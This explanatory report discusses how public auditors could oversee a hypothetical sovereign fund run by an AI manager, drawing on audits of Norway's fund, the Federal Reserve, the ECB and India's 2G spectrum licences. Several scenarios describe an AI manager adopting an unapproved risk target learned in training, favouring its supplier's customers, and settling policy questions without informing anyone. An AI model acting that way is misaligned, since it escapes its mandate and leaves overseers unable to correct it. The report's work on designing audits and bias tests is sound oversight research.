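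Norges Bank's Supervisory Council also asked about possible conflicts of interest among the external managers in Israel. It reports that the bank knew about relevant managers' ownership and links to the Israeli authorities but had not assessed them adequately. The bank began to review its procedures. Nobody established that the links had influenced an investment.

An AI manager owns no shares and has no personal ties to officials, so some conflicts of this kind would disappear. Its supplier would still have commercial interests. The supplier might sell software to companies in the fund's portfolio, or the fund might own shares in the supplier or its competitors. An auditor would have to test whether the system treated those companies differently, because a declaration of interests would not reveal such bias.

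The Supervisory Council's office has applied a simple form of such a test to human decisions. It examined 28 recommendations by the Council on Ethics to exclude companies for their conduct, made between January 2023 and October 2025, and found that Norges Bank had decided differently in five cases. The comparison could not show whether the bank was right, but it identified decisions that the bank could be asked to explain. An auditor could run the same comparison across millions of automated decisions if the fund kept suitable records.

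### Fraud and political direction

None of these Norwegian findings involved theft or a minister secretly telling the fund what to buy, so they are weak evidence that auditors would catch either. The auditors worked mainly from contracts, minutes, accounts and written answers that the bank and the ministry supplied. People stealing from a fund would have reason to falsify these records, and a government misusing a fund would have reason to suppress the audit.

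Norway's main protection against political direction of its fund is the independence of Norges Bank. *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025) explains that the bank chooses individual investments independently of the ministry. A minister who wanted the fund to rescue a particular company would have to persuade people at the bank, any of whom could refuse or report the request.

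An AI manager would replace many of those people. A corrupt official could no longer bribe a trader, but could try to bribe someone with access to the system's settings. A minister could press the operator for one small change, such as giving slightly more weight to keeping factories open in a region with a close election. The example fund's AI manager would then apply the change to 200,000 decisions a day. Each purchase might comply with the mandate and have a plausible financial reason, so an auditor who sampled individual purchases could find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the change to the settings and the record of who asked for it.

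## Central bank decisions that auditors may not examine

An auditor can look for evidence of political interference only where the law allows an audit. Central banks are the main precedent for restricting audits, because several legislatures have kept public auditors away from monetary policy. The operator of an AI manager could ask for the same protection, arguing that the AI's decisions are also technical, sensitive to markets and better kept away from politicians. The United States has debated its central bank's protection for decades.

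### The four exclusions

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the US central bank. It sets short-term interest rates, lends to banks, and buys and sells bonds. As Labonte (2014) explains in *Federal Reserve*, a report for Congress, GAO had no right to audit the Fed between 1933 and 1978, except in its work as the Treasury's agent. The Federal Banking Agency Audit Act of 1978 let the auditors in but kept four areas closed. Section 714(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* still lists them:

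- transactions with foreign central banks, foreign governments and intergovernmental lenders
- deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy, including loans to banks, the reserves that banks hold, and bond trading
- transactions directed by the Federal Open Market Committee, the group that sets interest rates
- discussions among the Fed's board members and staff about any of these subjects.

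GAO may audit everything else, including the Fed's supervision of banks and its part in the payment system. It completed 27 audits involving the Fed in 2011. It can look for waste, fraud and abuse, but it cannot judge whether a monetary decision made economic sense. An equivalent law for the example fund would let auditors check what the operator paid for its computers, but not why the AI manager bought a bank.

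The 1978 act did not mention the Fed's emergency lending powers, which the Fed seldom used. When the Fed used them heavily in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the accepted reading of the act was that auditors could not examine that lending either. An exclusion can therefore expand as the institution takes on new activities. If a law excluded the example fund's "investment decisions" from audit, the operator might later argue that these included the AI manager's votes on who should run the country's companies.

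### What Congress opened after the crisis

In 2009 Congress allowed GAO to audit emergency help to a single company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further and opened emergency lending programmes, ordinary loans to banks and bond trading, but only for four purposes. GAO may assess:

- the accounting and internal controls
- whether the security that borrowers provide protects the Fed and taxpayers
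- whether a programme unfairly favours some participants
- how the Fed chooses and pays contractors.

So GAO can ask whether a lending programme favoured one bank over another, but not whether the Fed should have created the programme.

The act also ordered a one-time audit of the crisis lending. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008, and the programmes that had closed lost no money. The regional Reserve Banks had signed 103 contracts with outside firms, worth $659.4 million in total. They awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mainly because of the urgency.

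Private auditors had checked the programmes' accounts every year and reported no significant problems, but GAO's wider audit found several. Reserve Banks had restricted access to one programme for at least 30 institutions because of concerns about the institutions' finances. For a few programmes, staff had no specific procedures for imposing or recording such restrictions, so the Fed could not be sure that it had treated similar borrowers alike. The New York Fed's rules did not specifically stop its employees from investing in some of the companies that received help. In 2009 the New York Fed let one company keep using a programme after a rule change that had probably made the company ineligible. Staff said they had consulted the Fed's board in Washington but had kept no record of doing so.

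The Fed has since carried out six of GAO's seven recommendations. The remaining one is for the board to write down which emergency decisions need its approval. GAO last asked about this in June 2021 and received no new information. The example fund would need a similar written list of the decisions that the AI manager must refer to a person.

Labonte was less impressed by the audit, since the Fed had already published most of the information in it. He also criticised a table that made it look as if the Fed had lent $16 trillion, when it never had more than $1.6 trillion in loans outstanding. GAO had added up every loan regardless of length, so a one-day loan renewed daily for a year counted 365 times. GAO labelled the table as unadjusted and followed it with an adjusted one, but the press widely cited the first. An AI manager's trading could be misread in the same way. If the manager bought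 1 billion of bonds each morning and sold them each evening, its purchases would total 250 billion over a year of 250 trading days, although it never held more than 1 billion at once.

### Attempts to open the rest

The House of Representatives voted to remove the four exclusions by 327 to 98 in 2012 and by 332 to 92 in 2014 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2017*, 2017). Neither bill became law, nor did the 2017 version. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that GAO would need only $6 million over five years, so cost was not the obstacle.

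The latest attempts to open these decisions to audit were still in committee in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) was introduced in January of that year, and the U.S. Senate's bill of the same name (2025) in July. The Senate bill had a hearing in December 2025, where its sponsor, Rand Paul, complained that the Fed had taken months to tell him how much interest it paid to individual banks.

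### An audit of the Fed's building works

Auditors may, however, examine the Fed's spending on its own offices. In September 2026, the Fed's own Office of Inspector General reported on the renovation of two buildings in Washington (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026). The construction budget had grown from $921 million in 2020 to $2.018 billion in 2024.

The Federal Reserve OIG examined the Fed board's construction project in detail. The board had chosen a type of contract that could have made the builder bear some of the risk of rising costs, but had never agreed a maximum price. It obtained the first estimate for the whole project almost four years after awarding the contract. Quarterly reports kept describing the project as "on track" without comparing it with a fixed budget or schedule. The board accepted all seven of the OIG's recommendations.

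Nobody outside the Fed has examined its largest recent monetary decision in this way. In *Central Bank Undersight* (2024), Levin and Skinner estimate that the bonds the Fed bought between 2020 and 2022 will cost taxpayers more than $1 trillion, at least 900 times the increase in the construction budget. That estimate leaves out any benefit the purchases brought to the economy during the pandemic, so it does not measure waste. No outside review has weighed the cost against the benefit.

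The exclusions also failed to keep politics away from the Fed. President Trump's administration wanted lower interest rates and used the renovation to put pressure on the Fed, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement*. The Justice Department investigated whether Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had lied to a Senate committee about the project. It dropped the case in April 2026 after a judge blocked its subpoenas. Powell had asked for the inspector general's review, which found mismanagement but no reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. The thorough audit gave the Fed some protection from its accusers.

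### The limits in Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom, the National Audit Office can review how well the Bank of England uses its resources, but may not question the merits of its policy decisions. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, may examine only the "operational efficiency" of the management of the European Central Bank (ECB).

The European Court of Auditors and the European Central Bank (ECB) have disagreed about what the auditors may examine. When the auditors examined the ECB's supervision of commercial banks for a report published in 2016, the ECB withheld documents that it considered outside their remit. The auditors said they could not reach full conclusions without those documents. In 2019 the two institutions signed an agreement on sharing information for audits of bank supervision.

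The British rule bars auditors from examining a question, while the American rule also bars them from examining categories of transactions and conversations. The European rule leaves more room for argument about which documents auditors need, and the ECB had an advantage in that argument because it held the documents. The example fund's operator could argue that the AI manager's logs are part of its investment decisions. The auditor could reply that the logs show how efficiently the operator runs the system. Both arguments would have merit, so the law would need to specify which records auditors can see and who settles disputes.

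### Political pressure

Supporters of the exclusions argue that audits would expose monetary policy to political pressure. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the financial crisis, said that lifting the exclusions would increase Congress's perceived influence over monetary policy and damage confidence in the Fed. GAO starts an audit when a law requires it or when a member or committee of Congress asks. A senator who disliked a rise in interest rates could request an audit of it, and officials who expected this might hesitate to raise rates before an election. Most economists think that central banks control inflation better when they can ignore political pressure.

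The House committee replied that audits would not harm the Fed's independence because GAO would not release confidential information. This addresses leaks, but a senator could pressure the Fed without leaking anything. Levin and Skinner make a better argument, that politicians should not interfere in monetary decisions but Congress should examine changes of strategy afterwards. The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Hold the Federal Reserve Accountable to the Public Interest* adds that the Fed's independence will remain politically viable only if Congress holds it to account. Later review reduces the risk of pressure but does not remove it, because officials can adapt their decisions to an audit they expect in two years.

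At the example fund, the people who control the AI manager's settings would face the pressure. Suppose the AI votes the fund's shares in favour of closing a steelworks, and angry politicians demand an audit. The board might tell the operator to make the system avoid closures. But a minister could also ask for that change in private, and barring auditors from examining any of these decisions would hide the request. If the audit office chose what to audit, instead of individual politicians, the fund could reduce the political pressure from audits without hiding private requests.

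### Market-sensitive information

The Fed has long argued that naming the banks that borrow from it could make depositors and investors panic. In the 1930s, when a US government lender published the names of the banks it had helped, depositors typically rushed to withdraw their money. Evidence from 2008 is mixed. Banks that took government capital faced no stigma at first, because all the major banks had taken it, but some later hurried to repay it to avoid looking weak.

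These are arguments against publication, and an audit does not require publication. Labonte stresses that oversight and disclosure are separate. GAO made the same point in *Federal Reserve System Audits* (1993), where it asked Congress to combine any wider access with a duty of confidentiality.

The example fund would need to keep some information secret. Suppose its AI manager plans to sell 40 billion of shares, 1% of the fund, over several weeks. If other traders find out and sell first, and the price drops by 3%, the fund loses 1.2 billion. Once the sale is over, the plan is of little use to other traders, so the fund could safely publish it a year later. A fixed delay would not protect the way the AI manager decides when to sell, because traders who learned its usual response to falling prices could exploit it for as long as the fund kept using the same model.

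### Candour

People may speak less frankly if they expect an outsider to read what they say. The exclusion for internal discussions keeps Fed officials' deliberations from auditors, but the Fed already publishes minutes of its interest rate meetings after three weeks and transcripts after five years, so officials know that the public will eventually read their arguments.

Levin and Skinner also point out that dissenting votes on monetary policy have disappeared while the exclusions have been in force, which makes it harder for Congress to see the range of opinion inside the Fed. This shows that keeping auditors out is not enough to produce open disagreement. It does not prove that the exclusions are useless, because there might have been even less disagreement without them.

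The argument has some force for the example fund's board, whose members might avoid awkward questions if auditors read every draft of the minutes. It has much less force for the AI manager's records, because the system has no career or reputation to protect. But the operator does have such interests, and if the operator expected auditors to read the logs, it could set the system to record less. The law could prevent this by specifying what the system must record.

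### Hindsight

Auditors review decisions after the results are known, and may blame officials for failing to predict them. The market value of the Fed's bonds and other securities fell by $1.4 trillion between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, according to Levin and Skinner. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and officials who bought them early in the pandemic did not know how far rates would rise. It is easier to say now that the Fed bought too many.

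The Fed could have recorded what it thought might happen, but Levin and Skinner complain that it gave Congress no risk assessment or comparison of costs and benefits at any stage of the programme. With such a document, an auditor could ask whether the Fed had considered a sharp rise in interest rates and had reasonable grounds for going ahead. Levin and Skinner accept that a legislature may be too slow to approve or review tactical decisions during an emergency, but this is no reason to prevent an audit a year later.

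The example fund's operator could have the AI manager record its forecast with every decision. Auditors could then take all the purchases that it gave a 10% chance of losing money and check whether about 10% of them lost money. With 50 million decisions a year, luck would affect the results less than it does for a central bank that sets interest rates a few times a year, but one unexpected recession could still cause losses on thousands of purchases at once.

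### Four ways to write the law

The central bank precedent is weaker for investment than it first appears, because an interest rate affects the whole economy, whereas an AI manager chooses between particular companies. The Fed came closer to making such choices in the financial crisis, when it decided which financial firms could borrow from it. Labonte calls these decisions arguably more political than ordinary monetary policy, and the Dodd-Frank Act specifically lets GAO check them for favouritism.

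A legislature that still wanted to protect the example fund would have four main options.

| Legal design | What auditors can do | American example | Main weakness for the example fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nothing in the protected area | The Fed's decisions on interest rates | A minister's secret request would stay hidden |
| Delayed access | See records after a fixed period | GAO's 1993 proposal for some confidential records | With a one-year delay, the AI would make 50 million more decisions before auditors saw an error |
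| Confidential access | See records at once but publish details later or never | Emergency lending since 2010 | The public has to trust conclusions it cannot check |
| Audit of process only | Check controls, contracts and consistent treatment | GAO's 2011 audit | A foolish purchase could pass if it followed the procedures |

A law can give auditors wide access to records while limiting what they may examine or publish. In 1993 GAO suggested that it might wait for access to some records. In 2010 Congress instead allowed GAO to see records of emergency lending whenever it asks, but required it to wait before naming borrowers. Congress also limited these audits mainly to questions of process. Norway's Supervisory Council similarly has wide access but a limited remit.

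GAO's duty of confidentiality depends on which law applies. When GAO audits assistance to a single company under the 2009 law, it must keep confidential details from the public but can share them with the responsible committees of Congress. For the wider programmes covered by the 2010 law, it must withhold borrowers' names even from Congress until the Fed publishes them. If the Fed has not done so within a year of the programme ending, GAO must release its full report. The law treats a programme as over two years after it stops lending, unless the Fed closes it sooner, so the full report could come three years after the last loan.

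The example fund would need a different timetable, because its AI manager is meant to run indefinitely. The delay before publication could start on the date of each trade, as it does for the Fed's bond trades, which the Fed must disclose within two years. For the model, the delay could start when the operator stops using that version. Auditors would have immediate access to the trade details, the model, and every instruction that changed the settings.

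Immediate access would give the audit office information that traders would pay for. US law requires GAO to protect the records from unauthorised access and to give the Fed a current list of the employees who may see them. The example fund could reasonably demand the same, since access would be much easier to police if it were limited to 20 named employees rather than open to an office of 500.

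## Judging investment decisions without judging policy

Some audit laws contain a merits restriction, which bars auditors from questioning the merits of policy objectives. An auditor who can see every record of an investment may therefore still not be free to criticise it.

### What the rule protects

Section 6 of the UK's *National Audit Act 1983* lets the head of the National Audit Office examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a public body has used its resources. Subsection 2 says this power does not extend to questioning "the merits of the policy objectives" of that body. If a government builds a railway to relieve crowded roads, the auditor must accept the aim but can ask whether the railway cost too much and whether the roads are less crowded.

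INTOSAI sets a different limit. Under its performance audit standard, as summarised in the Queensland Audit Office's *Auditing government policy* (2026), auditors do not question the intentions and decisions of the legislature, but do examine whether flaws in a law, or in how officials carried it out, kept it from achieving its objectives. INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2025) adds that auditors examine how well the legislature or the executive prepared a decision. So an auditor can ask what advice ministers had when they chose a policy.

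Queensland's Auditor-General cannot question the government's objectives or the priority it gives them. The office illustrates this with an imaginary government that sells country police stations to pay for a plan to cut serious crime by 10%. The auditor would not comment on whether to cut crime or on the decision to sell, but might comment on whether the 10% target was realistic, whether the stations sold for a good price, and whether redeploying existing officers would have been cheaper.

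India's limits are less definite. In *Arun Kumar Agrawal Versus Union of India & Others* (2013), the Supreme Court said the duties of the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor, include examining the "propriety" of decisions with financial implications, which is a broader test than efficiency. The court mentioned no rule like the British one for the auditor, but it noted that parliament's public accounts committee concentrates on how well the government carries out a policy, not on the policy's merits.

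The democratic case for the restriction is that voters can remove a government whose aims they dislike, but cannot remove an auditor. The restriction also protects the auditor. The Queensland Audit Office explains that taking part in political debate would make its head seem less independent, and the UK's National Audit Office, in *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016), calls the restriction "vital" to its own independence. If an auditor declared that a fund should support jobs instead of returns, members of parliament who disagreed would treat the next report as partisan.

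The main objection is that the restriction can shield bad decisions. Ministers decide what counts as policy, so they have a reason to apply the word to anything they would rather not defend. India's telecommunications ministry used the word this way in 2010.

### The 2G spectrum audit

In January 2008 the ministry issued 120 mobile phone licences in a single day. Each came with 2G spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones of that generation used. A nationwide licence cost 16.6 billion rupees, a price bidders had set in 2001, when the Indian market was still new.

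The CAG's report, *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010), estimated how much more the government could have earned. The government had not auctioned the spectrum, so the auditors used three substitutes for a market price. Their totals also cover spectrum that established operators had received beyond the amounts in their contracts.

| Evidence of the market price | Value of a nationwide licence (billion rupees) | Estimated total loss (billion rupees) | Objection |
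|---|---|---|---|
| An offer from S Tel, an applicant | 88 | 674 | The offer had conditions attached, and S Tel later withdrew it |
| A later auction of 3G spectrum | 168 | 1,766 | 3G prices were the wrong measure for a 2G operator's first spectrum |
| Sales of shares in two new licence holders | 78 to 91 | 577 to 696 | One of them said that buyers were also paying for the business it had built |

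The highest estimate is three times the lowest. The auditors called the loss "presumptive" and accepted that people could debate the amount, but said there had undoubtedly been a loss. The ministry called the calculation a hypothetical exercise.

The ministry also said, in a written reply that the Deccan Herald quoted, that decisions based on approved policy "cannot be assailed by the audit" unless the policy itself changed. It then told the Supreme Court that the CAG had no authority to question a policy decision, according to Governance Now's *CAG cannot question a policy decision* (2010).

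The CAG replied that the government was entitled to make the policy, and that the audit had examined how the ministry implemented it. This reply is convincing for most of the findings. In 2003 the Cabinet had approved a two-phase plan that would charge separately for spectrum in the second phase, but the ministry carried out only the first. The ministry also changed the application deadline retroactively and gave successful applicants less than an hour to collect their offers. The CAG found that 85 of the 122 licences went to companies that did not meet the ministry's own conditions. The auditors could establish all of this without judging how much a licence should cost.

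The loss estimate is harder to defend. All three methods assume that the government should have charged what the market would pay, but a government may sell spectrum cheaply so that phone companies charge their customers less. Part of the "loss" would then be the cost of the policy. In 2007 the telecoms regulator had advised against auctioning 2G spectrum, although it also thought the 2001 price unrealistic. The auditors could have avoided the problem by describing the figure as the revenue the government had given up, and leaving parliament to decide whether cheaper calls were worth it.

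### What the courts did

In February 2011 the Supreme Court said that the audit report could not be the only basis for cancelling 2G licences (Governance Now, *CAG report can't be sole basis for cancelling 2G licences*, 2011). A year later it cancelled all 122 licences and ordered an auction, finding that the ministry had issued them in a "totally arbitrary and unconstitutional" manner (Governance Now, *SC scraps 122 2G spectrum licences granted under Raja's tenure*, 2012). According to Common Cause's *2 G VERDICT*, the judgment established that ministers cannot use the "cloak of government policy" to protect arbitrary decisions from the courts. Krishnaswamy's *The Supreme Court on 2G* argues that the court sacrificed sound legal reasoning.

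In the criminal case, by contrast, a special court acquitted the former telecoms minister, A. Raja, and the others on trial in December 2017. The Delhi High Court agreed in 2024 to hear an appeal (South First, *Delhi HC admits CBI's appeal challenging acquittal of A Raja, others*, 2024), and investigators told the court in February 2025 that the appeal was ready for hearing (Rediff, *Appeal against 2G acquittals 'ripe for hearing', CBI tells HC*, 2025). The two results are compatible because an unfair process can break the law without anyone having committed a crime. Neither result depends on whether the state lost 577 billion rupees or three times as much.

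The 2013 judgment concerned a decision much more like a fund manager's. ONGC, a state-controlled oil company, had turned down a chance to buy shares in another oil company, Cairn India, at 355 rupees each, because its adviser's highest valuation was 331. A campaigner claimed that this had cost the state 1 trillion rupees. The Supreme Court of India refused to fault a decision made in good faith and in the public interest merely because it might turn out to be wrong. It also rejected a CAG finding about one of Cairn's oil fields, because the auditors had overlooked a contract clause that allowed more time for exploration. The judges wrote that audit reports command respect, but that people should not treat them as "gospel truth".

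An auditor can go further than these judges, who were looking for illegality or bad faith. A purchase can be honest, lawful and wasteful, and reporting waste is part of an auditor's job.

### Four layers of an investment decision

To apply the merits restriction to a fund, auditors must separate four layers of decision, because the restriction protects some much more than others. The table uses the example fund and assumes that it is legally required to earn long-term returns while supporting employment.

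| Layer | Example | What an auditor may ask | What an auditor should leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Earn long-term returns while supporting employment | Can anyone measure success? Do the two aims conflict? | Whether the fund should support employment |
| Mandate and risk limits | Borrow no more than 10% of assets | Did the ministry have sound advice? Did the fund stay within the limit? | How much risk the public should bear |
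| Strategy | Own more shipping companies than the benchmark does | What evidence supported it? What did it cost? Was there a better way? | Nothing, unless an elected body chose the strategy |
| Single transaction | Buy 10 billion of shares in one shipping company | Who had authority? Was the price fair on the information available? | Blame that rests only on the later result |

The mandate is the hardest layer, because a risk limit is partly an aim and partly a means. A 10% cap on borrowing reflects a judgment about how much the public can afford to lose, which is for politicians to make. But if the ministry copied the figure from another country's fund without analysis, an auditor could report that. The Queensland Audit Office lets its auditors comment when an objective is vague, conflicts with another or relies on poor information.

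Auditors should be fully free to criticize strategy, although they still need a way to tell poor judgment from bad luck. The British wording protects the policy objectives of whichever body the auditor is examining, so the example fund's board could shield its strategy from criticism by declaring that owning more shipping companies was one of its policy objectives. Queensland's rule is harder to exploit because it does not protect the frameworks and procedures that agencies adopt for their own work.

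### The AI manager leaves an industry

Suppose the example fund's AI manager sells all the fund's shares in steel companies over three months, for 120 billion. If the ministry had ordered the sale for environmental reasons, the auditor would accept the reason and check how the fund carried out the sale. Selling so quickly might, for example, have pushed prices down by 4% and cost the fund about 5 billion.

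If the AI manager sold its steel holdings because it forecast that steel would be unprofitable, the decision is strategy, and the auditor can examine the forecast and the alternatives. But a fund this large affects an industry when it leaves. The new owners may be foreign and may close the plants. Whether the country should have a steel industry is a question for parliament, not the auditor. The auditor can report that the AI manager settled that question in practice, and that the mandate did not require the operator to tell anyone first.

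### The AI manager keeps a loss-making employer open

The fund also owns a shipyard that employs 5,000 people and loses 250 million a year, or 50,000 per job. The AI manager keeps it open. If the law told the fund only to maximise returns, the auditor would ask for a forecast showing that the shipyard would recover. Without one, the manager would probably have breached its mandate.

The fund's legal mandate in this example also includes supporting employment, so the auditor cannot object to spending money on jobs but can ask whether the money could have achieved more. Retraining every worker at 40,000 each would cost 200 million, less than one year's losses. That comparison is fair if parliament wanted to keep people in work but irrelevant if it wanted the country to keep building ships, so the auditor needs to know which aim parliament had.

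The auditor can use the 2G audit as a guide to presenting the cost. The fund has actually lost the 250 million a year. Any estimate of what it could have earned by selling the site depends on a hypothetical buyer, so the auditor should publish that estimate separately, as a range and with its assumptions.

### The AI manager adopts its own risk target

In the last case, the mandate tells the fund to take "moderate" risk. The auditor finds that the AI manager has been working to a more precise target, a one-in-twenty chance of losing 15% of the fund, or 600 billion, in a year. Nobody at the operator chose this figure, which emerged during training without anyone noticing.

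This is the easiest of the three cases to audit, although it looks the most technical. Who approved the 15% figure is a question about authority, so the merits restriction does not apply. If the board's minutes show that its members had a loss of 10% in mind, the auditor can report that the AI manager's loss tolerance was 200 billion higher than they expected, without judging whether 15% is too high.

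The ministry could respond to the audit by adopting 15% as official policy, which would protect the figure from criticism in the next audit. The auditor could still ask what advice the ministry took, and should make clear that the ministry adopted the policy only after the risk had been taken.

### When software makes a vague objective precise

People can follow an instruction to earn returns "while supporting employment" without ever deciding how much return a job is worth. They argue about each factory and may treat similar factories differently. Software that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times can end up trading returns for jobs at a consistent rate, even if nobody wrote that rate down.

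An auditor could find this rate by experiment. The audit team would give the AI manager a thousand imaginary factories with different losses and numbers of workers, and see which ones it closed. Suppose it usually kept a factory open if the loss was below 60,000 per job per year. If the fund's loss-making companies employed 500,000 people, the AI manager would let them lose up to 30 billion a year to save those jobs, an amount large enough to be an election issue.

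The 60,000 figure is part of the AI manager's strategy, because the manager uses it to carry out its instructions, but it is also a policy judgment about how much the public should pay to protect a job. A strict reading of the merits restriction would stop the auditor from calling the figure too high or too low. But the auditor could publish it, explain that no elected person had chosen it, and criticise the objective for being too vague to determine what the figure should be.

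### Making the legislature choose in writing

The legislature could make these choices itself and write them down. It could vote on the largest acceptable loss, the value to place on a job, and a list of industries that the AI manager may not leave without permission. The auditor would then have clear criteria. The CAG's best findings in the 2G audit depended on such a document, the Cabinet's decision of 2003.

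The same decision also shows how a written policy can be used to deflect criticism. The ministry relied on it four years later to justify the old price, although the finance ministry had questioned it and the prime minister had asked for a rethink. A legislature's vote to value each job at 60,000 could likewise be cited long after wages and prices had changed, so each approved figure would need an expiry date.

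People can also exploit precise rules. If the law barred the AI manager from closing any company with more than 5,000 workers, a failing company with 4,800 would have good reason to hire 201 more. Banks would lend to it more freely, knowing that the fund had to keep it open. Politicians also have reason to prefer vague wording, since parties that disagree about the value of a job can all vote to "support employment". They might also approve whatever figures the operator suggested without understanding them, which would shield the software's choices from auditors' criticism in the way meant for the politicians' own policy choices.

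Because the legislature could not approve every setting, it could reserve for itself the few choices that decide who gains and who loses, such as the maximum loss and the value placed on a job, and require the board to approve the rest in writing. The audit law could then protect a policy objective only if an elected body had recorded it before the AI manager acted on it. A minister who wanted protection for a decision would have to sign it, and the auditor could criticise any unsigned choice.

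## Getting access to privately owned AI systems

Many choices that nobody signed off on would be inside software that the fund does not own. Suppose a private company supplies the example fund's AI manager, runs the model on its own computers and sells other versions of it to banks. The audit office has strong powers over the fund, but the fund may hold little more than a list of trades and a user manual. Similarly, the Dutch passport office could not check the accuracy of an algorithm it had outsourced. To learn more, the auditor needs a law or contract that gives it access to information held by the supplier.

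### Following public money into a company

Public auditors in several countries can already follow public money into private firms.

| Country | What triggers the right | What auditors can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal contract awarded without sealed bids | Records that directly pertain to the contract, and interviews with current employees | The right ends three years after the final payment and excludes small contracts |
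| Australia | Federal money that a firm receives for a government purpose, under an agreement or contract | Information, sworn evidence, documents and entry to premises | The audit may cover only the firm's work towards that purpose |
| United Kingdom | A contract or subcontract to supply a body whose accounts the national auditor examines | Documents about the goods or services supplied | The access is for financial audits |

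In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* requires each contract of this kind to let GAO examine the relevant records of the contractor and its subcontractors. A company does not have to create records it would not otherwise keep. The government can drop the requirement for a foreign supplier, in some cases without GAO's agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, GAO can subpoena a record that a company refuses to hand over and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but only if GAO already has a right to see the record by law or agreement.

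The scope of the right depends on the words "directly pertain". In 1974 GAO demanded cost records from the drug company Merck, which had sold the government standard products at fixed prices. Merck refused. In *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court let GAO see the direct costs of making the drugs, such as materials and labour, but not the costs of research, marketing or administration. Congress had added the word "directly" to stop auditors from "snooping" in private business. The government's lawyer had told the Court that this limit would leave GAO with records of an estimated 9% of Merck's costs.

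An AI supplier could argue that training a model is research too, and that it sells the same model to many customers. This argument would be fairly strong for training data but weak for records of the fund's own trades, because those trades are the service the fund is paying for. Merck also accepted that Congress could require companies to open all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. The statute's wording set the limit, so a legislature that wants wider access can provide for it in law.

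American purchasing rules, by contrast, currently restrict access to technical information. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal rules that agencies are using while formal rule-making is pending, directs them to buy commercial software under the same licences as the public. Agencies generally may not require a supplier to provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public. The paragraph on GAO's access to records stays in the contract unless the head of the agency waives it. If a fund bought its AI manager this way, GAO would keep its basic right of access to records, but the fund would probably get only the technical documents that any other customer receives.

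Australia goes further. Section 18B of the *Auditor-General Act 1997* now lets the Auditor-General audit a "Commonwealth partner", which includes a firm that receives federal money indirectly. In 2001 the government had preferred contract clauses to an automatic legal right to enter contractors' premises (Barrett, 2001). The Auditor-General can also question people under oath, and they cannot refuse to answer because of legal privilege or self-incrimination. However, a performance audit of a government business enterprise needs a request from parliament's public accounts committee. If the example fund had that legal form, the Auditor-General might have to wait for such a request.

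The British right of access comes from the Treasury's *Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 (Rights of Access) Order 2003*. The order covers any subcontract that helps to fulfil the main contract, which probably includes the fund supplier's contract to rent a developer's model. According to the official notes to the *Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000*, auditors also have a right to explanations. The order serves financial audits, so an auditor would have to rely on another power to examine whether the AI manager was good value.

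These laws mainly cover documents. That weakness matters more for AI than for drugs or railways, because an auditor may need to run an AI system on a case it has never seen. The result would be a new record, and American law does not oblige a contractor to create new records. Australia's "full and free access" to "documents or other property" comes closest to a right to test, but its drafters almost certainly did not have language models in mind.

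### Seven levels of access

An audit office would therefore have to specify what it wants to see. The table lists requests from least to most intrusive.

| Access to | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as trades and votes | Breaches of limits, and suspicious patterns | Why the system acted, or what it rejected |
| Logs | What information the system had and what steps it took | Anything the system did not record |
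| Testing | How the system responds to cases the auditors invent | Behaviour in cases they do not think of |
| Configuration and instructions | What the operator and supplier told the system to do | Preferences it learned in training |
| Evaluation results | What the supplier knew about its weaknesses | Weaknesses the supplier never looked for |
| Training data | Gaps, errors and overlap with the test data | What the model learned from the data |
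| Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Which internal features influence a decision | A reliable plain-language reason for every trade |

Suppose auditors suspect that the AI manager favours companies that buy other software from its supplier. The list of trades shows that these companies make up a larger share of the fund than of its benchmark, but they may be good investments. The logs show that the system read favourable news about them, but not whether it also favoured them for being its supplier's customers.

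With test access, the auditors could invent 1,000 pairs of companies that are identical except that one of each pair is the supplier's customer. If the system were unbiased, it would choose the customer about 500 times. If it chose the customer 560 times, the auditors would have good evidence of bias, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such experiments. But they would not know where the bias came from. The configuration might contain an instruction to prefer "trusted partners". If it does not, the supplier's own evaluations might show that its engineers had noticed the pattern and released the system anyway. The training data might include thousands of the supplier's sales brochures.

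If none of this explains the bias, the auditors could examine the model's weights. They could look for the part of the model that responds to the supplier's customers, suppress it and see whether the preference disappears. This takes rare skills and a lot of computing power, and it can fail.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a system inputs and read its outputs may miss serious failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. White-box access, which includes the weights, lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and investigate their causes. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and data about how the developer built the system, because these help auditors decide what to test.

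An audit need not start with the weights. For the example fund, a few pages of instructions could reveal more about a minister's secret request than the weights would. An audit office could use the first five levels routinely and keep the last two for cases where it can explain why the others were not enough.

### What suppliers disclose voluntarily

Asking suppliers to describe their own systems would be much cheaper. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, does this with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who sold AI to governments or worked for public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms separately on a three-point scale and settled their disagreements afterward.

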